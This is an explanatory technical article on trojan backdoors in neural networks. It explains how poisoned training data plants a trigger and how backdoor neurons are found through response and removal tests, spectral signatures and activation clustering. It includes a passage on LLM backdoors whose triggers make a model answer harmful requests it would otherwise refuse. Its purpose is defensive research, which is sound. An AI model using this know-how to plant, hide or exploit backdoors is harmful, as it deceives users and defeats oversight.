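# Signature neurons in targeted backdoors: what they are and how they are found during training

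## What a targeted backdoor is, and what counts as a signature neuron

A targeted backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. When the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network gives an output that an attacker chose beforehand. It behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the rule. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, and many papers call the result a trojan. Signature neurons are the units in such a network that respond to the trigger and carry its effect to the chosen output. Finding them may make it possible to remove the backdoor and keep the rest of the network.

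### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network calculates its output in stages. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of the pixels and produces a score for each label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. The stages in between are layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and the neurons of the next layer take it as one of their inputs.

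In convolutional networks, which most backdoor experiments use, a neuron is a whole output channel, the grid of values produced by sliding one small filter of weights across the image, with one value per position. Researchers then have to reduce the grid to a single number. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses the largest value in the grid before ReLU sets the negatives to zero. Averaging the grid is another option, but a sticker in one corner can change the maximum a lot and the average very little.

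Training sets the weights without anyone deciding what each neuron should respond to. An algorithm repeatedly uses a loss function to measure the error between the network's outputs and the correct labels, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

### How poisoned examples teach the rule

In the example that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, use to explain the attack, the trigger is a black square in the bottom right corner of an image and the target label is "0". With handwritten digits it would work like this. The attacker takes some training images, say a few 3s and 7s, stamps the square on them, changes their labels to 0 and puts them back. These are the poisoned examples. The victim then trains on the whole collection in the usual way. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write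 the quantity that training minimises as two sums:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $L$ the loss, $x_i$ a clean image with its label $y_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ a poisoned image with the label $\tilde{y}_i$. The training algorithm treats both sums alike. To shrink the second one, the network has to classify as 0 images that otherwise look like 3s and 7s. The square appears in all of these images and in none of the clean ones. Weights that detect the square and raise the score for 0 therefore reduce the loss while barely increasing the first sum.

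A small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), an early paper on detecting poisoned data, the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, needed as few as 250. The backdoored networks still classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as networks trained on clean data. Those 250 images are 5% of one class but 0.5% of the training set, and papers quote both kinds of percentage. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning rate as the share of the whole training set that is poisoned.

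Researchers use two numbers to measure how well an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the attack success rate, while the formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey includes the whole test set. With ten equally common classes, a perfect network with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 0% under Guo and colleagues' definition and 10% under the survey's.

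Why should training produce anything like a dedicated trigger detector? Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the answer exactly for a single neuron:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The first term is an ordinary weighted sum. The second is the square of the input's position along a direction $u$, the neuron's feature, weighted by $\beta$. The data are two clouds of points, one per label. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one cloud by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger's direction and gives those points the other label. If $u$ is at right angles to the trigger, training sets $\beta$ to exactly zero because the feature is useless. If $u$ overlaps with the trigger, the poisoned points make $\beta$ nonzero, in proportion to the overlap. When training can also adjust $u$, the overlap ends up between 0.6 and 0.95 of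 its largest possible value, so poisoning leads the neuron to detect the trigger. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, so a poisoning fraction of 1% lowers it by roughly a ten-thousandth.

The learned feature also lets an attacker poison less data without strengthening the trigger as much. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong for a model with fixed features, but only about three times as strong for the neuron aligned with the trigger. Seddik and Seddik found the same gap between fixed and learned features when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. A one-neuron model can't be used to determine whether a large network would concentrate its detector in a few neurons or spread it over hundreds.

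### Which inputs go to which label

The black-square attack is all-to-one because it makes the model classify every triggered image as 0. In an all-to-all attack, each original label has its own target label. The target is usually the original label plus one, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. *BAN* (2024), a paper on backdoor detection, also uses this rule.

Other attacks work on only one source class. *BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning to deep learning, contains a traffic-sign example in which a yellow square the size of a sticky note makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. But if only stop signs are poisoned, the training data doesn't determine how the network should treat the square on other signs. *T-Backdoor* (2026) describes a training set that combines mislabelled triggered images from the victim class with correctly labelled triggered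 images from the other classes, so that the network learns to ignore the trigger on those other classes. (The paper calls this "sample-specific", but Li and colleagues use that term for triggers whose pattern changes from image to image.) Such a backdoor would be useful to malware authors. *PBP* (2024), a paper by Nguyen, Tran and colleagues on removing backdoors from malware classifiers, reproduces an attack that hides a single family of Android malware, Kuguo, and leaves all other families detectable.

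Clean-label poisoning can have the same target as before, but the attacker teaches the rule differently. Anyone who looks through the training data may notice a 7 labelled 0, so a clean-label attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), the attack adds a faint ramp signal to 30% of the images of the digit 3 and leaves their labels correct. At test time, adding the same ramp to another digit makes the network more likely to classify it as a 3. Below 20%, the attack weakens rapidly. The trigger does less to reduce the training loss than it would on a mislabelled image, because a picture of a 3 already contains good evidence for the label 3. The paper contrasts its 30% with the 1–4% that ordinary label poisoning needs, but the two figures may be percentages of different totals, since 30% of one digit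 is only about 3% of all the digits.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so the natural measure is how much accuracy falls on triggered inputs. There is no single output to which the trigger's effect can be traced. Judging by its name, the "random target" attack on traffic signs in *BadNets* is closer to this kind.

The type of target affects which neurons to expect in the network. In an all-to-one backdoor, a neuron that detects the square and raises the score for 0 could be enough to cause the misclassification. It would not be enough in an all-to-all backdoor, because the attacker's intended output depends on the digit as well as the square. In a one-source-class backdoor, a neuron might respond to the trigger on every image, even though the trigger changes the output only for images of one class.

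### The response test and the removal test

A signature neuron has to pass two tests. The response test asks whether the neuron's activation changes when the trigger appears. Write $\varphi$ for the operation that adds the trigger and $a_k(x)$ for the activation of neuron $k$ on input $x$. The trigger-activated change is then

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[a_k(\varphi(x)) - a_k(x)\right],$$

the average difference between the same inputs with and without the trigger. *BadNets* already reported neurons that were active only when the sticker was present.

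The removal test asks what happens to the backdoor when someone switches the neuron off. Nguyen and colleagues make this precise in two steps. They first define a backdoor loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[D_{CE}(y, f(\varphi(x)))\right],$$

where $D_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. The label $y$ is the true one, so the loss is high when the trigger drives the network away from the right answer. The backdoor sensitivity of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ is the amount by which this loss falls when the neuron goes:

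$$\zeta(f, l, k) = \mathcal{L}_{bd}(f) - \mathcal{L}_{bd}(f_{-\{(l,k)\}})$$

If the model gives a triggered image's true label a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. If switching off one neuron raises that probability to 60%, the loss drops to 0.5 and the neuron's sensitivity on that image is 4.1. Backdoor neurons are the ones with high sensitivity. Zheng and colleagues had published the same two formulas in 2022, and they also defined a backdoor neuron as one whose sensitivity exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

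These formulas don't include the target label, so they measure whether the network recovers the correct label rather than whether it stops predicting the target label. Suppose removing a neuron changes the prediction for a triggered 7 from 0 to 9. The targeted attack has failed on that image, but the backdoor loss may have barely changed. For a targeted backdoor, it therefore makes sense to report the attack success rate alongside the sensitivity.

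Neither test implies the other, as an invented example shows. A network classifies an image of a 7, and only two labels compete, 7 and 0. The score for 7 is always 6. Three neurons contribute to the score for 0. Neuron A adds 4 whether or not the trigger is present, while neurons B and C add 2.5 each, but only when it is present. Without the trigger, the score for 0 is 4, so the network correctly answers 7. With the trigger, the score for 0 is 9, so the network answers 0.

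| Neurons removed | Score for 0, with trigger | Answer | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 3.05 |
| A | 5 | 7 | 0.31 |
| B alone, or C alone | 6.5 | 0 | 0.97 |
| B and C | 4 | 7 | 0.13 |

Neuron A fails the response test because its activation is the same with and without the trigger, yet removing it stops the attack. It supports the label 0, so removing it would probably also make the network misclassify some genuine zeros. B and C detect the trigger, but removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. The loss does reflect B's contribution, falling by about 2.1 when B is removed, but it falls more when A is removed, by about 2.7, so A ranks higher. The sensitivities of B and C do not add up to the effect of removing both, which is about 2.9. A neuron can also respond strongly to the trigger and contribute nothing, if the later layers give its activation no weight.

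Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores the joint effect of neurons and may pick out the wrong ones, though they consider it sufficient for their analysis. The practical remedy is to require both tests and to remove groups of neurons as well as single ones.

In their own experiment, they applied the tests in sequence. They trained a malware classifier with four fully connected layers on poisoned data, and a second one with identical settings on clean data. In each layer of the backdoored model, they selected the 20% of neurons with the highest sensitivity, then compared those neurons' activations on malware with and without the trigger. The activations shifted substantially in the backdoored model and hardly at all in the clean one, so the neurons selected by removal also responded as a group. The shift grew from layer to layer, which is a reason for caution about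 the response test, because a late neuron may respond only by passing on what earlier neurons detected. The top-20% rule also selects 20% of the neurons whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Zheng and colleagues' threshold can select no neurons, so they have to assume that an infected network contains at least one backdoor neuron. They also assume, from observation, that the average pre-activation differs markedly between clean and poisoned inputs only in backdoor neurons, and they say that their methods work only where this holds. This second assumption is the response test, restated as a hypothesis about the neurons that pass the removal test.

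The size of the set depends heavily on the method. The defence in *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) selects neurons by their difference in response and removes them. Removing about 1% of all neurons is enough to defend against the attacks it was tested on.

### The name

"Signature neurons" is not a standard term, and no paper appears to define it. Zheng et al. and Nguyen et al. use "backdoor neurons", while *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding et al., 2022) uses "backdoor-related neurons". "Compromised neurons" is also common.

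The closest term to "signature neuron" is the "neuron signature" of Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, but it means something different. In their scheme, the owner of a network deliberately plants backdoors as bait for people who search for small input changes that fool the network. The owner records the average activations of a late layer on inputs with the planted trigger as the signature, and the system flags any later input whose activations resemble it. Shan and colleagues found that the signature did not require any particular neurons. In a traffic-sign network, around 900 neurons drawn at random from all but the first two layers were enough to detect more than 96% of attacks. A trigger can thus change the activations of many neurons in a recognisable way, and we learn little from this about which neurons' removal would disable it.

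The word has several further uses in neighbouring work:

- A spectral signature is a statistical trace that poisoned examples leave in a network's internal representations, and it serves to pick out the examples.
- A model signature describes a whole network, so that a second classifier can sort backdoored networks from clean ones; *One-pixel Signature* (2020) and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization*, offer two versions.
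- A final-layer weight signature is a pattern in the weights that lead directly to the outputs.
- In research on stealing models through queries, such as *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), a neuron's signature is its weight vector, known except for its sign, and has no connection with backdoors.

### Who can run the tests

Both formulas above contain $\varphi$, the operation that adds the trigger, so only someone who has the trigger can compute them as written. This divides the people who look for signature neurons into three groups.

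An experimenter who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, the target label and which examples are poisoned. They can feed the network the same image with and without the trigger, measure every neuron's response, and test how removing neurons changes the attack success rate.

A trainer who gathers data from outside knows much less. Li and colleagues list the use of third-party datasets as one of three typical situations. Here the attacker controls only the data, while the defender controls the data, the training procedure and the finished model. The trainer does not know whether there is a trigger, what it looks like or which label it targets. But if there is one, it is in the training set, and the trainer can observe its effect on the neurons, mixed with the effect of thousands of clean examples. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a separate setting with its own method, which starts by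 training a network on the suspect data, knowing that it may learn the backdoor.

The user of a finished model has the hardest task. In what Guo and colleagues call full control, the attacker did the training and could choose the data, the labels and even the loss function. The user can measure clean accuracy, but the attacker made sure it would look normal. Nguyen and colleagues write for this user. The defender in their paper has the model and a set of trusted examples that is small relative to the training data, but knows neither the trigger nor the poisoning rate. Their main experiments set aside 10% of the training data, which is 60,000 files for the larger of their two datasets, though they report that 1% is enough.

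Without the trigger, this user cannot calculate backdoor sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues use this measure only to study a backdoor they had planted, and their removal method finds neurons in a different way. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs through an online interface can run neither test, because both require access to individual neurons.

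## Comparing activations when the trigger is known

The response test is easiest for an experimenter who planted the backdoor. Defenders who don't know the trigger still benefit indirectly, because researchers use the test's results as ground truth for evaluating methods that must work without the trigger.

### The procedure

The experimenter should measure the attack success rate before looking at any neuron, since a network that never learned the backdoor has no signature neurons. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* when they compared ten attacks on image classifiers. On one dataset, BppAttack succeeded 73.6% of the time when 5% of the training set was poisoned, and the most responsive channel in the last convolutional layer changed by 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, the success rate was 1% and the largest change was 0.39, so the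 second network looks stealthy only because the attack failed.

If the backdoor works, the experimenter continues as follows:

1. Take clean inputs that were not in the training set, and leave out those that already belong to the target class, where the backdoor has nothing to change.
2. Add the trigger to a copy of each input, at the strength the attacker would use on the finished model. Some attacks train with a fainter trigger. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, one of them changed pixels by at most 6% of the brightness range during training and by up to 19% afterwards.
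3. Run both versions through the network and record every neuron's activation at a chosen layer.
4. For each neuron, subtract the activation without the trigger from the activation with it, and average over all the pairs (a later section covers how many pairs this takes).
5. Rank the neurons by this average, the trigger-activated change.
6. Set a cut-off and treat the neurons above it as candidates for the removal test.

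The choice of layer in step 3 affects the result. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses the last layer before the label scores, on the grounds that the effects of all earlier layers accumulate there and act directly on the output. Someone who wants to know where the network first detects the trigger has to examine earlier layers.

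There is no agreed rule for the cut-off in step 6. Keeping a fixed number or share of neurons is simple, but like the top-20% rule in the malware experiment, it always returns candidates. The alternative is to keep only outliers, such as neurons whose change exceeds the layer's mean by $u$ standard deviations, with $u$ chosen by hand. This can return an empty list, which is correct for a clean network but can also happen when a backdoor changes many neurons by similar amounts.

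### Signed and absolute change

The average in step 4 comes in two forms. The signed form is the $\Delta_k$ of the previous section, the mean of $a_k(\varphi(x)) - a_k(x)$. The absolute form, for $n$ inputs $x_i$, is

$$T_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert a_k(\varphi(x_i)) - a_k(x_i)\right\rVert_2 .$$

If the activation is a single number, the double bars mean the absolute value of the change. For a convolutional channel, they mean the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every position of the grid.

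Zheng, Tang and colleagues named the measure in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) and used the absolute form. This is a different paper from the one on pre-activations. They trained a backdoored ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and calculated $T_k$ for every channel. In some layers, a few channels had far higher values than the rest. Iwahana and colleagues use the signed form.

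The signed form can hide a strong response. Suppose the trigger raises a neuron's activation by 2 on half of the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Then $\Delta_k$ is zero and $T_k$ is 2. This could easily happen in an all-to-all backdoor, where the trigger must push different digits towards different labels. The signed form also requires reducing each grid to one number first, which can hide the effect of a trigger that warps the image, since the warp may move a channel's peak to another position without changing its height.

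The absolute form can't show whether the trigger excited or silenced a neuron, and because nothing cancels, small irrelevant disturbances add up. The effect is larger on large grids. If every position changes by 0.1, $T_k$ is 3.2 for a 32 by 32 grid but 0.4 for a 4 by 4 grid. Ranking neurons by $T_k$ therefore makes sense within a layer but can mislead across layers.

Some researchers take the absolute value of the signed average. This keeps silenced neurons near the top of the ranking, but changes in opposite directions still cancel in the average. Computing both $\Delta_k$ and $T_k$ takes almost no extra work. If $T_k$ is much larger than $|\Delta_k|$, the neuron's response depends on the image or on the position within it, and the neuron deserves a closer look.

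### An example with four neurons

This example uses a small hypothetical network with four neurons in its last layer, unrelated to the three-neuron network in the previous section. An experimenter has averaged each neuron's activation over many images, with and without the trigger, and read off the weights connecting each neuron to the target label.

| Neuron | Mean without trigger | Mean with trigger | Signed change | Weight to target label | Effect on target score |
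|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4.2 | +4.1 | 0.8 | +3.28 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| C | 1.5 | 3.5 | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +1.20 |

The trigger raises the target score by 4.53, and A supplies almost three quarters of that. A is nearly inactive on ordinary images, so it is what people usually mean by a trigger detector. B is always active, and the trigger barely changes its activation.

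Ranking neurons by response isn't enough, as C and D show. The signed ranking puts C second and D last, although the change in C adds nothing to the target score and the change in D adds 1.2. D has a negative weight, so it helps the attack by becoming less active. It subtracts 1.8 from the target score without the trigger and only 0.6 with it. The absolute ranking ties C and D, assuming that each neuron changes by about the same amount on every image. An outlier rule also misses D. The four absolute changes have a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 1.42, so a cut-off one standard deviation above the mean keeps only A.

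D also complicates the removal test. Setting its activation to zero removes the remaining −0.6 and raises the target score further, on clean images as well as triggered ones. Undoing D's part in the attack would require restoring its normal activation of 3.0 on triggered images, as discussed in the section on causal tests.

The last column is the change multiplied by the weight, and it distinguishes C from D. Iwahana and colleagues apply the same logic to a whole layer. They add each neuron's average change to its activation on a clean image, then pass the results through the final layer's weights for all labels to approximate the network's output on the triggered image. The calculation has to include all the labels because the network's answer depends on which score is highest. C is harmless in the example only if its weights to the other labels are also zero. With a weight of −0.5 to the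 true label, C would lower that label's score by 1.0 and help the attack as much as a neuron that raised the target score by 1.0.

This multiplication works one layer before the output. A change in an earlier layer passes through more neurons and ReLUs before reaching the scores, so no single weight measures its contribution.

### Separating the backdoor from the sticker

A yellow square on a traffic sign is a visible object, and a network without any backdoor will respond to it as well. The experimenter therefore needs a control. Tajalli and colleagues train a second network on the clean data, measure the absolute change in both networks and divide one by the other:

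$$R_k = \frac{T_k^{\text{backdoored}}}{T_k^{\text{clean}}}$$

If neuron C also rises by 2.0 in the clean network, its ratio is 1 and the response has nothing to do with the backdoor. The division assumes that channel 17 has the same function in both networks, which isn't guaranteed when they are trained separately. Comparing the distribution of changes across a layer would be safer than comparing individual channels.

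To exclude neurons like C, Tajalli and colleagues also multiply the ratio by a measure calculated from the network's weights, which they describe as the channel's influence on later layers. But the measure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who define it as an upper limit on how strongly a change in the image can change the channel's activation. It covers only the path from the image to the channel, so a channel with no connection to the output could still get a high score.

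Tajalli and colleagues point out another weakness of the combined score. One of their ten attacks, DFBA, writes the backdoor directly into a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, the largest absolute change in the last convolutional layer was 413 for DFBA, while no other attack exceeded 15. Yet DFBA's combined score was 10.2, below the 16.2 of an ordinary sticker attack, because they average this score over all the channels in the layer, which can hide the single neuron that matters most.

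The Grond attack, which is designed to avoid conspicuous channels, is at the other extreme. In the same tests it had a success rate of 92.9%, and its largest change was 2.4, compared with 3.9 for the sticker attack. When the top-ranked channels stand out so little, any cut-off is rather arbitrary.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a clean base model and its backdoored version, so the prompt's content can't explain differences in activation. The method ranks features, which are patterns of activation extracted by an auxiliary network, by the size of their average shift between the two models and keeps the top $k$. It requires a clean copy of the model. Any other change that the backdoored model picked up in its extra training will also affect the score, unless one runs the prompts without the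 trigger as well and subtracts that shift.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

The traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* gave early evidence that such neurons exist. It averaged the activations of the network's last convolutional layer over clean images and over images with the trigger, and plotted the difference. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not seem to affect the layer's other neurons.

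The plotted network had learned the untargeted random-target attack, so the three groups of neurons detect the trigger but don't steer the network toward one chosen label. A further experiment suggests that they contributed to the errors. The attacker multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20, and a user then adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers. The amplification lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%. Amplifying a random set of neurons by the same factor would have been a useful comparison.

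Trigger detectors appeared at different depths in different networks. In the handwritten-digit networks of *BadNets*, where the trigger always sat in the same corner, some first-layer filters were dedicated to it. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters. The paper attributes this to the stickers appearing at many sizes and angles, which may have led the network to build up its detector over several layers. An experimenter who examined only the first layer would have missed the trigger neurons in the traffic-sign networks.

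In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual order by selecting neurons for their contribution to the output before comparing activations. They trained one clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and eleven with different backdoors. In each network, they used SHAP, an attribution method that divides a model's output among its parts, to find the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that contributed most on poisoned inputs. They then compared these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned samples. In the backdoored networks, the two sets of activations were far apart, with much higher values on the poisoned samples. In the clean network, where the trigger from *BadNets* served as a dummy, the two sets were indistinguishable.

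The clean network is an important control for a top-1% rule, and selecting neurons by contribution avoids the problem of neuron C. But a neuron that contributes heavily on poisoned inputs can also contribute on clean ones, and Cheng and colleagues argue that recent attacks are designed to hide the backdoor in such hybrid neurons. Removing a hybrid neuron removes part of the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy.

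Their experiments with capping activations show how closely the two roles can overlap. Against one advanced attack, they capped every neuron at its own clean mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. A loose cap of 3.5 standard deviations kept clean accuracy at 90%, but the attack still succeeded 20% of the time. A tight cap of 1.5 lowered the success rate to 4% but also reduced clean accuracy to 40%. Tuning a separate cap for each neuron gave a 4% success rate and 91.6% clean accuracy. So the trigger pushed some neurons well outside their normal range and left others within it, and no single threshold worked for all of them.

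### A test on a reinforcement-learning agent

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) looks for the same effect in an agent that learns from rewards. The agent moves through MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The map contains a "river" of lava and an extra row of three lava squares. When the two line up to form a cross, the backdoor makes the agent walk into the lava. Each element of the trigger also occurs in ordinary maps, so nothing looks out of place.

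They recorded the activations of the 256 neurons in the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions. They collected 3,219 samples with the trigger in the agent's view and 3,682 with the goal in view, each set from a separate 1,000 episodes. For each neuron, they applied the Mann–Whitney U-test, which ranks the activations from both conditions together and checks whether those from one condition rank higher than chance would explain. Many neurons differed significantly between the conditions, some responding more strongly to the trigger and others to the goal.

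However, the two conditions differ in more than the trigger. They also differ in whether the goal is visible, how much lava is nearby and probably how far the agent has come, and any of these could change a neuron's activation. A closer match would use each map twice, the second time with the extra lava squares moved one step out of line.

The test is also a poor measure of how large a difference is. With more than 3,000 samples on each side, a tiny shift is enough for significance, and Vyas and colleagues show neurons that passed although their medians barely differed. Samples from the same episode resemble each other, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 of 256 neurons would pass by chance alone. The rank test is useful for discarding neurons with no consistent response, but the size of the change is a better guide to which ones to examine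 first.

The activations could still be used to detect episodes with the trigger. Vyas and colleagues recorded each neuron's normal range, from its 2nd to its 98th percentile, over 10,000 episodes without the trigger. Their detector flags an episode when too many neurons leave that range. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

### Planting a backdoor on purpose

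A trainer who doesn't know of any trigger can create one. The trapdoor defence of Shan and colleagues, the source of the term "neuron signature", does this to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs to which an attacker has made small changes calculated to produce a wrong label.

The trainer picks a label to protect and a trigger, for instance a faint square of 6 by 6 pixels in the corner, and trains the network to give that label whenever the square is present. After training, the trainer runs many inputs with the square through the network and stores the average activations of the layer before the label scores:

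$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[g(\varphi(x))\right]$$

Here $g$ is the list of all activations in that layer. An attacker who later searches for a small change that produces the protected label will tend to find the planted shortcut, because it is easier to reach than the network's natural weaknesses. The resulting input then activates the network in much the same way as the square does. For every new input $x$, the system calculates the cosine similarity

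$$\cos(g(x), S) = \frac{g(x)\cdot S}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert S\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the two patterns have the same proportions, and raises an alarm above a threshold. The trainer sets the threshold from clean images, so that for example 5% of them cause a false alarm.

$S$ is the average activation with the trigger, without the clean average subtracted, so it includes neurons that are active on every input, such as B in the four-neuron example. If that network had a trapdoor, its stored pattern would be (4.2, 2.1, 3.5, 1.0). The average clean pattern has a similarity of 0.55 to it, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate the two. Without neuron A, which contributes most to the backdoor, the similarity of the clean pattern rises to 0.76, still below the threshold. The system can therefore detect the trigger without A, partly because of C, which has no effect on the output.

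The same thing happens in real networks. In the traffic-sign classifier of Shan and colleagues, detection stayed above 96% at a false-positive rate of 5% with about 900 randomly drawn neurons. By "neurons" they seem to mean single positions in the grids, because they call 900 much smaller than one convolutional layer, and no convolutional layer of that network has more than 128 channels. The result therefore doesn't show how many channels respond.

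It does show that the response is widespread. If only one position in a thousand changed with the trigger, a random sample of 900 would miss all of them about 40% of the time, and detection could hardly stay above 96%. This is consistent with the few dedicated groups in *BadNets* if a small number of neurons respond very strongly and many respond slightly. A plot of average differences reveals the strong responses, while cosine similarity over hundreds of positions also detects the weak ones.

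A stored pattern is also easier to evade than these detection rates suggest. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who tested the defence before publication, searched for inputs that produce the protected label while keeping their activations as far as possible from $S$. On handwritten digits, he succeeded almost 90% of the time against the full pattern, but only about 40% of the time when the defender compared a random 5% of the neurons. If the defender always compares the same neurons, an attacker can design inputs that avoid matching them.

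In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant their own backdoor to counter one planted by someone else. The triggers they studied make a language model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For each trigger, they calculated the signed change in a whole layer's activations over 50 examples, then compared the directions of these changes between pairs of triggers. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words or two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Some pairs of different types still reached 0.6 to 0.8. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that part of this similarity may reflect the similar answers that the triggers produce.

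The trainer can use this overlap. During fine-tuning, they mix in 200 examples that pair a dummy trigger of their own with harmful answers, and afterwards they train the model to refuse when it sees the dummy trigger. This also greatly reduced the success rate of the attacker's backdoor. The trainer didn't need to know the attacker's trigger or which neurons carried the backdoor, but they did need to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted.

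## Finding the neurons while training on data that may be poisoned

A trainer who gathers data from outside has no known trigger to add to clean inputs, but any poisoned examples are already in the training set. Most methods try to identify these examples, which the trainer can then compare with the clean ones to find the signature neurons. A smaller group of methods examines the neurons directly. Nearly all of these methods first let a network learn the backdoor, at least partly, because the trigger can't be detected in the activations until the network responds to it.

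### Spectral signatures

The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* starts after an ordinary training run. The trainer records the activations of a late layer for every training example and sorts the examples by label. Write $R(x_i)$ for the list of activations of example $i$ and $\bar R$ for the average over the $n$ examples with the same label. The covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R(x_i)-\bar R\right)\left(R(x_i)-\bar R\right)^\top$$

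records how strongly each pair of activations varies together. From it, the trainer can calculate how widely the examples spread along any direction in the space of activations. The top direction $v$ is the one with the widest spread. Each example then gets an outlier score,

$$\tau_i = \left(\left(R(x_i)-\bar R\right)\cdot v\right)^2,$$

which is its squared distance from the average along $v$. The trainer deletes the examples with the highest scores under each label and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

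Poisoned examples get high scores because they pull the top direction towards themselves. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images under one label is poisoned, and their average activations differ from the clean average by $\Delta$. The covariance of the mixture is then

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

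The last term adds spread only along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, $v$ turns towards $\Delta$, and the poisoned examples lie far out along $v$. The paper proves that the method separates the two groups when $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the condition holds when the two averages are at least about $11\sigma$ apart. This condition is sufficient, and its constants were not optimised, so the method can work with a smaller separation.

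The trainer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. Because the target label is unknown, the method deletes one and a half times that number of examples from every label. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 250, it deletes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of which are clean.

The main results include eight attacks with 250 poisoned images each. Before the deletion, between 74.2% and 99.8% of the triggered test images received the target label. After retraining, every attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Fewer poisoned images escaped deletion when the network had learned the trigger better. For the weakest attack, 57 of the 250 remained, for the next three, 24, 10 and 7, and for the four attacks with success rates above 97%, none. This fits the theory, since a network that responds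 weakly to the trigger produces a small $\Delta$. The method can also miss some poisoned images and still work, because the backdoors that leave the most poisoned images behind are the ones that need the most examples.

The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images, so the separation depends on the network amplifying the trigger.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also sort the activations of a late layer by label, but they divide each label's examples into two groups. They compress each example's activations to ten numbers, then apply k-means, an algorithm that places two centres to minimise the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre. A 7 with a trigger and the label 0 should still activate neurons that respond to 7s, along with those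 that respond to the trigger, so it should be far from the genuine 0s.

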